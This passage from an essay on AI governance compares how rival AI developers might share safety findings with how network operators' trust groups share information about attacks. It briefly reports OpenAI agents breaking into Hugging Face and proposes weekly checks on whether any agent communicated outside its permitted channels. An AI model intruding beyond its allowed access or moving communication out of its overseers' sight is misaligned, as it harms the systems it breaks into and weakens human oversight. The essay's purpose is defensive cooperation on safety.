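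However, the evaluator might not be free to say so, because each company would want its secrets kept. Zarkesh also expects ambiguous cases and judgement calls even with evaluators. A company can also withdraw a voluntary invitation. Amodei says the White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

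Employees who change jobs could also expose a breach, since they know what their old company knew. Confidentiality agreements limit this. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports complaints from current and former staff that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Still, a manager who decides to hide a danger has to consider that everyone who knows about it may eventually work elsewhere.

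### Penalties that miss their target

Operators themselves only partly meet the condition that punishing a rival should do little harm to the punisher. Small networks can disconnect from each other without losing much, but when Level 3 cut off Cogent, it isolated more of its own customers' addresses than of Cogent's.

Unlike network operators, AI developers do not carry each other's traffic, so one could stop sending warnings to a rival without disturbing its own customers. This would mainly harm people who use the rival's models, and everyone else if the rival then had a serious accident. The threat of expulsion would also be weakest against the company whose contributions matter most. Suppose a group finds 100 flaws a year and one member finds 60 of them. If the others expel that member, it loses 40 warnings a year and each of the others loses 60.

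A developer can also restrict what rivals do with its products. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development because it feared helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. The case shows that a developer has something to withhold, although Anthropic did not impose the limit to punish anyone for keeping a secret. If several developers imposed such limits together, they could face an antitrust claim for a boycott.

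The job market may provide a less damaging penalty. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic loses nothing by this, and nobody's users become less safe. However, this is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic's example can influence companies it has alienated. Candidates can respond only to practices they have heard of, so they could reward a company for publicly joining an exchange but wouldn't know whether it was holding back its most important findings.

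### Staff who move between rivals

Network engineers have to deal with other companies to do their jobs, while many other roles at a provider require no such contact, one engineer told Collier and Clayton. At NANOG meetings, organisers pair first-time attendees with veterans who introduce them to possible peers. In the corridors, engineers tell each other the real reasons for outages, on the understanding that what they say won't be repeated widely.

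AI researchers can build a model without speaking to a competitor, but many of them used to work for one. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. John Schulman helped found OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at a third developer, Thinking Machines. Korbak moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. These careers show that personal ties between developers exist, but not how common such moves are. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, so its staff may have fewer recent colleagues at other companies than one might expect.

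On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of competing developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

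Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough and probably understate support among researchers, because LinkedIn's totals include many people in other jobs. Senior scientists were much more likely to sign than employees overall. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division all signed.

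Support was uneven across the industry. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta account for 1,116 of the 1,134 signatures in a copy of the list saved on the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but their employees account for only some of the remaining 18. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing.

The statement is good evidence that researchers at rival companies share a worry, but weaker evidence that they would help a rival against their own employer's wishes. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, Amodei signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Most employees of those two companies therefore risked little by signing, although 267 people across all the companies chose to remain anonymous. The Decoder also concluded from the signatories' published comments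 that they did not all agree. The signatories were asking a government to act, but Schulman's comment was closer to how network operators work, since he wanted developers to start designing the tools voluntarily without waiting for Washington.

A smaller letter from February 2026 is a better test of loyalty across company lines. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed it in solidarity with Anthropic, which was refusing to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time, so the employees were supporting a competitor on a question that could have cost their own companies business. But signing a public letter does not show that they would tell a competitor about an embarrassing flaw.

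Zarkesh's experience suggests that contact can build trust. After leaving Anthropic, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other developers, in AI safety and in the media, and came to think his earlier view of Altman had been "far too cynical". But this is one person's experience, and he changed his mind only after he left.

A shared identity was not enough to make network operators work together on denial-of-service attacks. Network engineers had known each other since the 1990s, but they generally considered these attacks a problem for security staff. The tracing scheme gave them a specific job to do and led them to see it as part of their own profession. AI researchers may already have enough of a shared identity, but most of them lack a regular task that involves their counterparts at other companies and a clear statement from their employer that they may do it.

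### Information that can decide who wins

Operators rarely lose customers by warning a competitor about an attack. Many providers did withhold information that revealed who their customers were, as with the routing database of 1995.

AI developers have more to lose than network operators from sharing information, particularly findings about dangerous capabilities. Safety research also overlaps with product development, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some dangers and also makes the model easier to sell. A company that shares a flaw without the fix keeps its advantage, but the public would be safer if every developer had both.

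Companies can change their minds about which information is too valuable to share. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of how well successive base models predicted text, a measure of progress in the first and most expensive stage of training. Zarkesh calls this some of the most closely guarded information in the industry. OpenAI released it without any assurance that competitors would do the same, which Zarkesh regards as an act of good faith that could lead to an agreement on pace.

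He also points out that OpenAI may expect to benefit if the industry adopts this particular measure. The companies that fought Conficker had mixed motives too, so this is not a strong objection. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI could choose what to publish and when, whereas a company that has just discovered a danger can't wait until sharing the news suits it.

### Trust groups as the closer model

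Peering is a poor model for sharing safety information. Peering works well because both networks benefit at the same time and can see whether the link is up. A developer that shares a warning can't count on an immediate benefit and can't see what its rivals are withholding.

Members of trust groups have faced both problems. They pass on secrets that mainly protect other people, they don't track exactly who owes whom, and they can't be certain what a colleague has left out. Their information is also more like the developers', since people can use it to stop an attack but it would help the attacker if it leaked.

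An NSP-SEC member could often stop an attack by logging into a router, but few AI researchers can change a released model on their own authority. Operators also held different pieces of the same evidence because attack traffic crossed several of their networks, whereas a model's strange behaviour in an internal test may leave evidence at only one company. AI developers are more like network operators when they deal with jailbreaks and distillation, because the same people may be targeting several developers at once.

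Four features of trust groups could still be useful to AI developers. The first is that they admit individuals and vet them. The right members would be people who run safeguards, supervise agent tests or lead incident response, and who can get a filter changed or a test stopped. Existing members could vouch for newcomers from other companies, as they do at NSP-SEC. This should be easier in an industry where many people have worked for two developers. Because people move between companies, membership should be suspended when someone changes jobs until the group approves them again in the new one. After the dismissals at OpenAI, few researchers are likely to join without written permission from their employer.

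The duty to act would let members see part of how each company behaves. If a member posted a jailbreak on Monday, every other member would have to confirm by Friday that their company had tested it, and later that it had dealt with any problem. They wouldn't have to say whether the jailbreak had worked, because a court might treat that as an admission. The group would know which members never answered, though it still wouldn't know what anyone was withholding.

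Regular requests for information could discourage developers from withholding it. A neutral organisation could send them a short weekly list of jailbreaks to test, much like Clayton's Monday list of attacks, along with a few standard questions, such as whether any agent had communicated outside its permitted channels that week. A company that wants to hide such an event can now say nothing. If it had to answer every Monday, somebody would have to write a false "no", and colleagues who knew better might object or later join a rival. AI researchers, like network operators, would probably find a lie harder to forgive than a mistake. Some companies' lawyers might forbid any answer, but a sudden refusal would also be informative.

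Expulsion needs the most adjustment. NSP-SEC could remove one engineer among many and carry on much as before. If a group of six or eight AI developers expelled a company, that company's users would be left without protection. The group could instead expel the individual who had leaked or never contributed, and let the company nominate a replacement. This would be a light first penalty, but it would still hurt in a profession where people care what their peers think. Expulsion would be unfair to someone who had stayed silent on a manager's orders, though, and the replacement might receive the same orders. The group would then need to penalize the company, perhaps by delaying its access to less urgent material while still warning it about immediate dangers.
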